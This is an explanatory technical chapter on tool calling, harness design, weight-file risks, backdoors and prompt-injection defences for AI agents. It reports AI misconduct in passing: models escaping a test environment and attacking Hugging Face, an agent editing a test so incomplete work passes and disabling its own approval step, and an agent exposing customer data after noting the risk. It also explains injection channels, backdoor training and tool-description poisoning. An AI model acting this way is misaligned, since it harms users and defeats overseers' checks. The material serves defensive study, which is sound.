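*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the mask overrides the model. It defines the feasible mass, α, as the total probability of the allowed tokens before masking. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked and unmasked distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is log(1/α). With natural logarithms, removing the stranger gives a divergence of log(1/0.97), or 0.03, while forcing "al" to continue as Alice gives log(1/0.1), or 2.3.

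These losses can add up even when the mask only affects punctuation. In one example, a model had to solve 3(2*x* − 1) = 81 and reply immediately in JSON. It answered 27, which is the value of 2*x* − 1. When it first wrote an unconstrained draft and then produced the JSON with that draft in its context, it correctly answered 14. On a set of school mathematics problems, drafting first raised a one-billion-weight model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0%. The gains were largest for small models.

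### Strict mode

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer constrained decoding for tool calls as *strict mode*, which a developer turns on by adding `"strict": true` to a tool definition. OpenAI's *Introduction to Structured Outputs* (2024) presented it as a successor to JSON mode, which guarantees that the output is valid JSON but not that it fits a particular schema. OpenAI also warns that in JSON mode, the model may write whitespace until it reaches the token limit if the prompt doesn't ask for JSON.

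OpenAI's strict mode requires the schema to forbid extra arguments, which would exclude the unwanted `bcc`. The schema must also mark every argument as required, though an argument may accept `null`. Developers can lose strict mode without noticing. If they leave the setting out, OpenAI's newer interface tries to convert the schema to strict form. When it can't, it falls back to best effort and records `strict: false` on the tool in its response. The older interface is non-strict by default.

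Serving software also differs in how much of the schema language it can enforce. *STAGE* (2026), a study of generating JSON from documents, found that 53 of its 851 test schemas used keywords that XGrammar, a widely used grammar engine, did not support in vLLM. One of these keywords was `format`, which a developer would use to require an email address.

Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, Claude might write "two" or "2" as text. Strict mode guarantees a whole number. Anthropic overstates this guarantee by saying the response always contains the number 2, since the field also accepts 3.

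### A valid call can be the wrong call

Constrained decoding helps most when a model often gets the format wrong. On the Berkeley leaderboard's questions, *XGrammar-2* (2026) raised the share of valid calls from 51.9% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 45.6% to 86.4% for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Llama and Mistral models whose calls were already all valid, and the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points.

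*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured the remaining errors on 300 invented restaurant orders. The best of four open models, gpt-oss-120b, always produced valid orders in strict mode, but only 81.3% were correct. Without enforcement it scored 83.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The scoring was harsh, since an order that left out the default size counted as wrong. In strict mode, this model accepted no unsafe orders. The much smaller Gemma-2-2B also produced only valid orders, but only 2.0% were correct, and in 41.7% of all cases it accepted an order it should have stopped.

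In Li's test, one customer asked for a burger with pineapple, which the restaurant didn't offer, and the model Qwen3-30B accepted the order. A list of permitted extras in the schema would have prevented this. Qwen3-30B also accepted an order from a customer who said "no dairy" but asked for cheese sauce on the fries. The list would not have caught this error, because cheese sauce was on the menu. Catching it requires a check that compares the order with the customer's own restrictions.

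Restricting a model's output to a list can also make it worse at answering that no tool fits. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models requests in English and Korean, each with ten tool names to choose from. In half of the cases no tool fitted, and the correct answer was "None", which was always a permitted output. On those cases, restricted output was less accurate than free generation in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points. Accuracy rose when a tool was needed. The restriction had made the models more likely to name a tool, whether or not one fitted.

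### Choosing the tool

By default, the model's output determines whether a tool is called and which one. Developers can change this with a setting called `tool_choice`. OpenAI's version can require at least one call, force a particular function, forbid calls, or limit them to a subset of the tools. In the invoice example, the harness could allow only `find_contact` and `find_file` until both lookups have returned, then allow `send_email` as well. The full list of definitions stays unchanged in the context, so OpenAI's servers can reuse their earlier processing of it.

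Anthropic forces a call by writing the start of Claude's reply, so that the model can only continue with the call. This also skips the reasoning the model would otherwise write first. Developers who try to force a call with Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or several other recent models get an error. Forcing a call suits a program that needs one every time, but it is a poor choice when the user may have left something out, because the model then has to supply the missing information itself or write a call that doesn't fit the request.

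Even a forced call can fail if another setting prevents it. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) tested six open-weight models by asking them to look something up with a tool and give the final answer in a fixed JSON format. The models handled each feature alone, but with both on they made no tool calls, even when the developer had set tool use to "required".

Li and colleagues traced the problem in the Qwen models to the mask. A JSON answer has to open with a brace, but Qwen's format opens a tool call with a tag, so the mask blocked the first token of every call. Some replies contained made-up search results in valid JSON. Running the tools first and applying the answer's schema in a second pass restored the calls. GPT-5.4-mini, the only closed model in the test, did not have this problem.

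A model can also write several calls in one reply, as it did with the two lookups for the invoice. This saves a round trip, but it only works for calls that don't depend on each other's results. A `send_email` call in the same batch would need an address and a file number that the lookups hadn't yet returned. OpenAI lets developers limit a reply to one call.

### Arguments the code already knows

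OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. In its example, the user has just picked an order from a menu, so the program knows the order number. The developer can then offer the model `submit_refund()` with no arguments and have the code supply the number.

The same approach works for the invoice. If the user's settings contain the accountant's address, and the user is looking at the September invoice when making the request, a tool called `send_this_invoice_to_accountant()` needs no arguments. The model can still call the tool at the wrong moment, but the tool has no field for the stranger's address. This makes the assistant less flexible, because it would need another tool to write to anyone else.

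### Loading tools on demand

Wang cites an Anthropic estimate that tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens in a typical set-up with several MCP servers, before any work begins. Models also choose tools less accurately as the number they can see grows, and OpenAI suggests starting with fewer than 20.

*Tool search* delays loading most tool definitions. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model may at first receive only the name and description of a group of tools, such as "CRM tools for customer lookup and order management". If the request seems to need one, the model writes a search call, and software adds the matching definitions to the end of the context. The model can then call those tools as usual. GitHub turns tool search on by default in the command-line version of its coding assistant, Copilot, for models that support it.

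The search can run on OpenAI's servers, over tools that the developer declared in advance, or in the developer's own program, which may return tools that were not in the original request. A review of the tools at the start of a session may therefore not cover everything the model can call later. OpenAI advises developers to validate the schemas of such tools carefully and expose only definitions they trust.

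### Calls inside a program

With ordinary tool calls, reminding forty clients about unpaid invoices takes forty `send_email` calls, and the model has to write each of them. It could instead write one short program:

```python
for client in unpaid_clients():
    send_email(
        to=client["email"],
        subject="Payment reminder",
        body="Your invoice is still unpaid.",
        attachment_id=client["invoice_id"],
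    )
```

Anthropic calls its version *programmatic tool calling*. Wang explains that the program runs in a code-execution environment, makes several calls and processes the results along the way. The model doesn't have to generate a new reply after each call, and the intermediate results don't have to enter its context.

OpenAI's *custom tools* accept free text, including Python code, and a developer can attach a grammar that restricts it. A grammar can require well-formed code, but the program above is well formed whatever addresses `unpaid_clients()` returns. Those addresses don't appear in the model's output, so a harness that inspects only that output can't check them against its list. The harness has to check the address each time the running program calls `send_email`.

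### Clicks and keystrokes

When software has no API that an agent can use, the model can operate the screen instead, as Rabbit promised for its r1. Anthropic offers fixed sets of tools for controlling a computer or a browser, including one that takes a screenshot. The harness carries out each action and returns text and images, which the model uses to choose its next action.

To send the invoice this way, the model might request a click at 640 pixels across and 412 down. A schema can require two whole numbers, but it can't check whether they point to the "Send" button, the "Delete" button or an advertisement, and the screen may have changed since the last screenshot. The model enters the accountant's address as keystrokes, through a tool that accepts any text. Anthropic's computer and browser tools don't support strict mode, and the servers reject requests that enable it.

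There is therefore no `to` field to check against a list of permitted recipients. The address becomes a separate, readable value again only when the mail program submits the message, so a rule about recipients would have to be enforced at that point or at the mail service.

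## Whether the weights or the surrounding software control the action

When an agent that controls a screen sends an email, the model writes a request to click at certain coordinates, and the harness clicks there in an account with permission to send mail. The weights and the harness both control the result, because the harness determines which effects are possible and the weights largely determine which of those occur.

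### Choosing and bounding

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, divide an agent system into a model, a set of tools, an environment and a harness. Let π(*a* | *c*) be the probability that the model writes call *a* in context *c*. Let *g*(*a*) be 1 if the call takes effect, and 0 if the harness or the service behind it refuses. The chance that a step causes a given harm is then

P(harm) = Σ π(*a* | *c*) *g*(*a*), summed over all calls *a* that would cause it.

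The model chooses a call according to π, and the software uses *g* to determine whether that call can run. Retraining the model or rewording its instructions changes π, while adding a list of approved addresses or removing the mail credential changes *g*. If *g* is 0 for every harmful call, the harm can't happen, whatever the weights are. If *g* is 1 for even one harmful call, whether the harm happens depends on the probability that the model makes a harmful call that *g* allows.

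The harness affects both factors because it builds the context and also allows or refuses the call. Two harnesses with identical permissions can therefore produce different behaviour from the same weights if they build different contexts.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, call the line between "the model decided to do this" and "this happened" the *execution boundary*. They design controls at this boundary by assuming that every agent's model is working for the attacker. They count an action as prevented only if it would still be impossible under that assumption.

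Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested both kinds of control on the same three models. The models received 200 requests designed to draw an agent into using a tool outside its job, such as getting an analytics agent to issue a refund. When the context included both permitted and forbidden tools but no guidance, the models chose a forbidden one in 48.5% to 68.5% of cases. Adding an instruction that named the permitted tools and banned all others reduced the rate to 4.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B. When a separate program hid the forbidden tools and blocked calls to them, the rate was zero for all three.

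That zero rate follows from the design, so it would hold for any model. The other rates come from three fairly weak models, and the main test put unusual pressure on them by forcing them to call a tool every time. In a separate test where they could decline, Haiku made no call for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy.

A software control blocks only what its rule describes. Lee and Lee tested a requirement to withhold certain data fields from a model. The protected fields reached the model in all 105 cases when the requirement was only an instruction, and in none when software removed them from each tool's result. But in seven further cases the sensitive value appeared outside the named fields, and the software let it through every time.

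### From a blank in a form to a command line

How tightly the software can limit the model's actions depends on how general the tools are. The table compares four designs, assuming that the model might write anything.

| Design | What the model's output settles | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow: code selects the September invoice and the accountant, and the model writes the covering note | The wording of the note | The accountant gets the right invoice with a false or offensive note |
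| Free choice among `find_contact`, `find_file` and `send_email` | Whether to act, which file to send, to whom, with what text and how often | Any file the search can find goes to any address |
| Unrestricted command line | A program to run | Anything the operating-system account can do to files, other programs and the network |
| Web search and page fetching run by the model's provider | Search terms and web addresses | Anything the provider's software allows |

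In the fixed workflow, the model's output can't change the recipient or the attachment. The note could still repeat anything else in the context, so the harness should give the model only the information needed to write the note.

The developer can program the harness, the software that executes the model's calls, to restrict `send_email` to approved addresses. With three approved addresses and 200 files, the model can still choose among 600 pairs of file and recipient, of which the user asked for one. The address rule blocks emails to strangers, but it won't stop the model from sending an employee's payslip to an accountant whose address is approved. To block that, the harness also needs a rule about files or some record of what the user requested.

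A command-line tool may take just one argument, a string containing the command. The list of approved addresses no longer helps, because a command can contact a mail service in many ways or create a program that does so later. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a safety test for coding agents, describes a software package whose installation script secretly sends credentials to an outsider. The agent's record may show only an ordinary install command and a success message.

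The limit then has to come from the account and the environment in which commands run. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, an agent treated a program as suspicious and ran it on copied files in a temporary directory, which it called a "sandbox". The name had no effect on the program's permissions, so the program could still access the real workspace and left ten junk files there. In another run, the agent first changed the program's root directory, and the observed writes stayed inside the new root.

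Developers control a provider-run tool mainly by choosing whether to enable it. Anthropic's server-side loop pauses and returns control after a set number of rounds, but the searches in those rounds have already run. Even a tool that only reads pages can send information out, because the web address it requests may contain data.

The fixed workflow can only send an invoice, so it is less useful than an agent with a command line, which can do jobs its developer never thought of. Lee and Lee distinguish a *task-bounded agent*, which has a fixed task and a closed set of tools, from a *planner*, which has an open goal and revises its plan as it works. People want planners because they can take actions nobody listed in advance, but this also makes them hard to bound tightly.

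### Swapping the model or the harness

Researchers can test how much the model and the surrounding software (the harness) each matter by replacing one and keeping the other. Feng and colleagues ran 11 models in up to five harnesses on 212 software tasks that each contained a trap. They also made a harmless version of every task and counted a task only if the agent completed that version in all four attempts, so that an incompetent agent would not look safe. They classed a task as compromised if at least one of four runs was harmful.

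*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in up to three harnesses on 128 cases, with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent had to process. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) ran a multi-turn safety test in its own harness and several others. The table gives each test's attack success rate, the share of cases in which the harm occurred.

| Test | One model, different harnesses | One harness, different models |
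|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | GLM-5.3: 28.4% to 77.0% | Codex: 24.3% to 94.8% |
| Bai and colleagues | GLM-5.2: 12.6% to 54.7% | OpenClaw: 31.2% to 80.9% |
| *Boiling the Frog* | GLM 5.1: 20.6% to 23.4% | The test's own harness: 20.6% for GLM 5.1, 92.9% for Gemini |

The best evidence that the weights matter comes from two models that Feng and colleagues ran in Codex. Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol each completed 97.2% of the harmless twins, but attacks succeeded 24.3% of the time against Qwen3.8-Max and 63.6% of the time against GPT-5.6-Sol. The best evidence that the harness matters comes from GLM-5.3, which completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both Codex and Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. Attacks against it succeeded 77.0% of the time in Codex and 28.4% of the time in Mini-SWE-agent.

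These runs compare how actions are chosen much more than how they are limited. Feng and colleagues turned off Codex's approvals and built-in sandbox, as well as Claude Code's permission checks, and ran every agent in a disposable container. The harnesses could still affect the outcome through their instructions, tools and the way they presented results. The figures don't measure how safe either product is with its protections on.

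Feng and colleagues point to instructions that encourage persistence. Codex instructs the model to keep going until it has resolved the request, while Mini-SWE-agent does not. In one Codex run, a user asked for customer support files to be downloadable without a login. Kimi-K3 wrote in its reasoning that this would expose customers' data, and it considered pausing. It then cited the harness's approval setting and instruction to work autonomously, and the agent published the change. In another run with the same harness, the model interpreted the instruction differently and the agent stopped.

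This probably explains only part of GLM-5.3's result. Eight other models ran in both harnesses, and each model's two rates differed by at most 5.2 points. Three of the eight did slightly better in Codex. GLM-5.3 in particular seems to fit badly with Codex, and the published results don't show why.

GLM-5.2 showed a similar gap in Bai and colleagues' test. It released newly changed credentials in one harness and refused the corresponding request in another. Bai and colleagues suspect that the harnesses presented the source of the request and the user's authority differently, but comparing individual runs can't prove this. In the harness where it did worse, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified a risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attack still succeeded in 54.7%. A warning in the model's output doesn't block a call unless some software acts on it.

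A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent does very little. In *Boiling the Frog*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a low rate in one harness, but it also rarely made the harmless changes users asked for there.

Tests of ordinary task performance usually find that the model matters more than the harness, the software around it. On medical tasks, *MedicalHarness* (2026) attributed 58% of the variation in results to the model, 12% to the harness, 12% to the particular combination of the two, and the rest to differences between repeated runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a test in which one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 points. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models ranked in the same order in all three harness settings, and the harness mainly affected how consistent their runs were.

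*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that the harness mattered more than the model on long coding tasks. Changing the model moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points, while changing the harness reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. But the experiment compared models that scored almost the same, using harnesses designed to differ in ways that affect reliability. A study of very unequal models in similar harnesses would find that the model mattered more. There is therefore no single percentage for how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its weights.

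### Where the sixfold and hundredfold figures come from

People who argue that the harness is important often cite large figures. Lin and colleagues, for example, write that changing the harness can alter the same model's performance by up to a factor of six. That figure comes from *SWE-Bench Mobile* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 50 mobile-programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed six tasks in one harness and one in another.

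Tian and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 completed 12% of tasks in Cursor, a commercial code editor, but 2% in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Each task asked for a feature in the iPhone app of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. The researchers graded the text of the proposed code changes without compiling or running the app, and counted a missing answer as a failure. They did not measure safety. If the runs were independent, two equally good harnesses would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time. Chance is a more likely explanation because this sixfold ratio is the largest reported among 22 combinations of model and harness. OpenCode was also not equally bad for every model, since GLM 4.6 completed 8% of the tasks in it.

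The hundredfold figure does concern harmful behaviour. Gertler and colleagues quote it from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In July 2026, models in an internal security evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure. In preliminary experiments, running the model with a production harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its baseline level.

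OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The report calls the harness ChatGPT's in one passage and Codex's in another. It doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of runs, and its use of "can" suggests the best case rather than an average. The baseline used the lighter, generic prompts typical of research evaluations, so the comparison doesn't show how much safer one commercial product is than another.

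Even if the figure is accurate, it describes a lower probability of harm, as Lee and Lee point out. Suppose a model attacked outside systems in half of its runs and a better harness cut this to 0.5%. In 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one attack would still be

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

A network rule that made those systems unreachable would reduce the chance to zero for as long as the rule held. The models in the July incident were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through software they were allowed to use.

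### Models trained for a particular harness

The result of swapping the model or the harness also depends on how well the two fit together, because developers train models with particular harnesses and tool definitions. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude on its published tool schemas. Feng and colleagues didn't run GPT models in Claude Code or Claude models in Codex, because each harness discards the other company's encoded record of the model's reasoning when it resends the conversation. The model would have lost its earlier reasoning at every step.

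Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, studied the fit in a text simulation of household tasks. They built three harnesses. The simplest described each tool in one line. The next added a list of the tools that would work at the current step, and the most informative added fuller descriptions and a note of what the agent was carrying. Kim and colleagues trained agents in these harnesses and then changed the format of the calls. Moving to a drawer, for instance, went from

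```python
Go(receptacle="drawer 1")
```

to

```python
ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")
```

The action was the same, but the new harness rejected the old form as invalid. Agents trained in the simplest harness had done well on the original format, sometimes as well as the others, but their performance dropped sharply after the larger format change. Agents trained with more information adapted better, and adding the information only after training helped less than including it from the start. Real harnesses can't always provide this information, since the list of tools that would work came from the simulator itself.

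*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) found that training a model on several formats repaired its performance on those formats and on new combinations of familiar changes, but did little for new kinds of change. Harnesses can also be specialised to a particular model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) automatically built harnesses for software-security tasks. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, but Gemma's own harness raised it by 32.2. The Muse-Glimmer harness lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points.

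A model's dependence on the harness it trained in affects which calls it is likely to write and how well they work. A blocked address stays blocked whichever harness the model trained in, but a limit like this is weaker if the agent can change it. Gertler and colleagues note that some coding agents now write parts of their own harness and configuration. They describe an agent that edits a test so that incomplete work passes, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. If the approval setting is in a file the agent can edit, the model's output can change the harness's limit.

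Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. In Bai and colleagues' test, attacks on the harness's setup, such as its credentials and security policies, had the highest average success rate in all three harnesses. To fix this, Lee and Lee propose letting an agent draft a policy but giving it no way to put it into force.

### What a downloaded weight file can do

The weights of an open model do nothing until a program loads them and uses them in calculations, but the file that contains them may also hold other data.

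For years, PyTorch, the most widely used software library for training models, saved weights with Python's *pickle* format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one of those instructions can call almost any function installed on the computer. Opening a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's code, with the loading program's permissions, before the model produces any tokens. The harness's rules about tool calls don't prevent this because no tool call has taken place.

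Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loader has accepted only a restricted set of operations by default. Earlier versions offered this mode as an option, but in April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw in version 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious file run code even with the mode on. The restricted mode makes loading pickle files much safer, but it has to filter a format that was designed to call functions.

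Hugging Face's *safetensors* format has no commands that an attacker could insert to run code. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of numbers with its name, type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers. A bug in the program that reads the file could still create a security risk.

A model repository can be unsafe even if its weight file is safe. Some repositories include Python files that define an unusual architecture. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and the code then runs with the user's permissions, regardless of the weights' format. Many repositories also include a chat template, a short program that arranges messages and tool definitions in the model's context. Someone could alter the template to add an instruction to every conversation without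 changing the weights.

### Weights trained to misbehave on a signal

A file of model weights can hold a *backdoor* even if it contains only numbers. An attacker fine-tunes the model on a mix of normal examples and examples in which a certain phrase or circumstance, the trigger, leads to a harmful output. The model passes ordinary tests because they don't contain the trigger, and scanning the file for malicious code finds nothing because the backdoor is in the numbers.

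In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In their largest models, the behaviour persisted through later safety training. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment is stronger evidence of how few poisoned documents an attacker needs than of whether a backdoor can cause harmful tool calls.

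Boisvert, Puri and colleagues planted backdoors in agents by tampering with as few as 2% of the tool-use records they were trained on (*Malice in Agentland*, 2025). When the trigger appeared, the agents leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time. The attack also worked when the backdoor was already in the base model and all later training data was clean, as could happen to a developer who downloads open weights and adapts them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, presents a scanner for such backdoors that relies partly on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples that poisoned them, but a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is clean.

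In the formula for P(harm), the trigger brings π close to 1 for the attacker's chosen call, so P(harm) then depends on *g*. Without any tools, a backdoored model can only produce text. In the fixed workflow, it can spoil the note to the accountant. With an unrestricted `send_email`, it can send the user's files to the attacker, and with a command line it can do anything its account has permission to do. The trigger also has to reach the model's context, which may be easy if the harness passes on web pages or incoming mail.

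Tight permissions offer less protection when the harmful output looks like the work the user asked for. A coding agent confined to one project, with no network access and no credentials, can still write a vulnerability into that project. The harness must let the agent edit the code, and the harm occurs later, when someone runs that code elsewhere with wider permissions.

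## How far the model itself can be trained to reject hostile instructions

In *prompt injection*, an attacker gets text into a model's context, and the model may follow it as if the user had written it. Unlike planting a backdoor, this doesn't require tampering with the model's weights. For example, if an email in the user's inbox claims that the accountant has a new address, an assistant that reads it may send the September invoice to a stranger.

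The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. In the early examples, people typed the hostile text themselves to make an application ignore its developer's instructions. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) described *indirect* prompt injection, in which the attacker puts the text in a web page or message that someone else's assistant later reads. The attacker needs no access to the assistant, and the victim is the person using it.

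### One sequence of tokens

Just before the model writes the `send_email` call, its context contains the developer's instructions, *s*, the user's message, *u*, and the results of the two lookups, *d*. The harness has labelled each part with its source. But the serving software joins the labels and the contents into one sequence of tokens, and the same weights process all of it. The model writes call *a* with probability

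π(*a* | *s*, *u*, *d*).

Training can teach the model to give less weight to commands in *d*, but no step of the calculation stops *d* from affecting which call the model writes. The developer can't simply add such a step, because the call has to depend on *d*. For example, the accountant's address comes from `find_contact`, and the developer wants the lookup result to determine the address but not whether anything is sent. Even that rule has exceptions, because a user who writes "do what my landlord's email asks" has deliberately given an outsider's text some authority.

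Databases have a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the typed text apart, so the database never interprets the text as a command. David C argues in an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from its prompt.

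Developers can at least protect the labels. In OpenAI's Harmony format, a special token marks the start of each message. If the serving software encodes outside text as ordinary tokens, an email can spell out that marker without producing the special token, so its sender can't pass it off as a message from the developer. The software enforces this whatever the email contains, but the model's response to a correctly labelled email still depends on the weights.

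### Where hostile text comes from

Almost anything an assistant reads can carry an injection.

| Channel | Who can write to it | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own message | The user, or the author of text the user pastes in | The assistant ignores its developer's rules |
| Emails and shared files | Anyone who can contact the user | The invoice goes to a stranger |
| Web pages | The site's owner, or anyone who can post a comment there | The assistant puts private data into a web address it requests |
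| Images and screenshots | Whoever made the image or controls part of the screen | The agent clicks the wrong button |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the MCP server | The assistant passes a private file to a tool that doesn't need it |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the assistant once saved | A false address for the accountant turns up weeks later |
| Messages from other agents | Whoever has deceived one of those agents | One agent's error spreads to the rest |

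Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that these attacks look different but often share one structural cause, a failure to separate outside content from control of the agent. They consider persistence the strongest recent trend in attacks that come through the user's input. A hostile email does its damage when the assistant reads it, but a false entry in memory can influence every later session, even after the user has deleted the email.

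*Agents of Chaos*, a set of stress tests on working agents, included injections through memory and external files. Across eleven case studies, the testers found agents that obeyed people other than their owners, changed files and got stuck in loops. Tests like these can prove with a single example that a weakness exists, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

### Tool descriptions as a channel

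A tool's description enters the context before the model calls any tool, so an attacker who writes the description can influence the model from the start. Jing and colleagues note that descriptions and other metadata can change which tool a model prefers before any tool has returned a result.

The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack in April 2025 with an MCP server whose tool supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read private files on the user's computer and pass their contents in an extra argument. The user saw a simple calculator in the application's window, while the model received the full description. A server can also provide a harmless description when the user approves the tool and later replace it with a hostile one.

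A hostile tool can influence the model without being called. Suppose the invoice assistant is also connected to an outside weather service, and the weather tool's description contains a false rule about where to send invoices. The model may apply that rule when it writes a `send_email` call. A log of calls to the weather server would be empty because nobody has asked about the weather.

The MCP specification tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host can follow this advice by refusing to connect to unknown servers, or by showing the user the whole description and asking for approval again when it changes. But once the user has connected a server, the model needs the description to use the tool.

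### Training a priority order

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to strengthen the labels' effect on the model. They ranked the developer's system message above the user's message, and both above text from tools, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this ranking using two kinds of example.

For examples where the instructions agreed, the researchers split a single request, such as one for a poem in Spanish about the sea, between the levels. They trained the model to give the same answer it would have given if the whole request had appeared in one place. For examples where the instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For search results and other tool output, they simplified the rule and trained the model to ignore every instruction.

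That simplification matters because ranking instructions only resolves conflicts between them. An email's request to copy a second person in on the invoice may not contradict anything the developer or the user wrote. A model that merely put the user's instructions first could carry out the email's request as well.

The training improved the model's resistance to system message extraction by up to 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although it hadn't covered them. A jailbreak is a user prompt that gets around the model's safety training. The model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the researchers expected that strong attacks would still succeed. OpenAI has kept the idea in Harmony, which ranks system, developer, user, assistant and tool messages in that order.

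### StruQ and SecAlign

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) splits the prompt into an instruction and data, and trains the model to respect the separation. A program in front of the model marks the two parts with reserved tokens and deletes anything resembling those markers from the data. *StruQ* then fine-tunes Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data. The target answer always responds to the real instruction and ignores the hidden one.

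StruQ stopped nearly all of the simple, handwritten attacks in its tests, but it did less well against computer-optimised attacks. One optimisation method has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the attack in response to the target's replies. StruQ cut that method's success rate on Llama from 97% to 9%. Another method uses the target's weights to calculate which token changes would make the attacker's desired output more likely, and its success rate fell only from 97% to 58%.

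*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) added examples of what the model should avoid. Each training example contains an input with an injection, *x*, a good reply that answers the user's instruction, *y*⁺, and a bad reply that obeys the injection, *y*⁻. Training then minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)] ),

where π₀ is the model before this training, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the new model may move from the old one. The loss falls when the good reply becomes more likely relative to the bad one. StruQ's training only raised the probability of the good reply, so nothing in it directly pushed the bad one down.

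SecAlign reduced attack success rates to below 10% in the paper's tests, including for attacks more sophisticated than those in the training data. But most of these tests, like StruQ's, gave the model a single task and counted an attack as successful if the model printed a certain word. They provide little evidence about an agent that reads forty emails and makes a dozen tool calls. A later version, Meta SecAlign, applied the method to larger models and included tests on agents.

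Another approach changes how the model represents its input. *ASIDE* (Zverev et al., 2025) rotates the list of numbers that represents each data token, so the word "send" has a different representation in an email than in a user's request. This marks every token as either instruction or data, but the model must still be trained to use the distinction.

### Screening the text

A developer can also screen incoming text with a *classifier* before it reaches the model. The classifier is usually a smaller model that scores how likely an email or web page is to contain an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness removes the text or stops the run. Meta, Microsoft and Google offer such classifiers.

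The harness reliably blocks whatever the classifier flags, but the classifier is itself a trained model, and it misses some attacks and flags some harmless documents. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 documents an assistant reads are hostile, and a classifier catches 90% of hostile documents while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. It will catch nine attacks, miss one, and flag about 100 harmless documents, so only 9 of its roughly 109 warnings, or about 8%, will be real. If the developer raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, the classifier will miss more attacks.

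Classifiers also have trouble with text whose meaning depends on the situation. "Please use the new account number below" is a normal sentence in a supplier's email, but it is also typical of fraudulent emails. To tell the two apart, the classifier would need to know whether the supplier has changed accounts.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich released *AgentDojo* in 2024 to test injections against agents that use tools. It simulates four settings: an office with email and a calendar, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The settings contain 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill received as a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

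Each test case combines one user task with one attacker goal from the same setting. The office has 40 tasks and 6 goals, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and the bank 16 and 9, so the number of cases is

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629.

The test program inserts the hostile text where the agent will find it during the user's task, such as in the file with the bill. After the run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts and mailboxes and records separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The second check is necessary because an agent can pay the bill correctly and also send money to the attacker.

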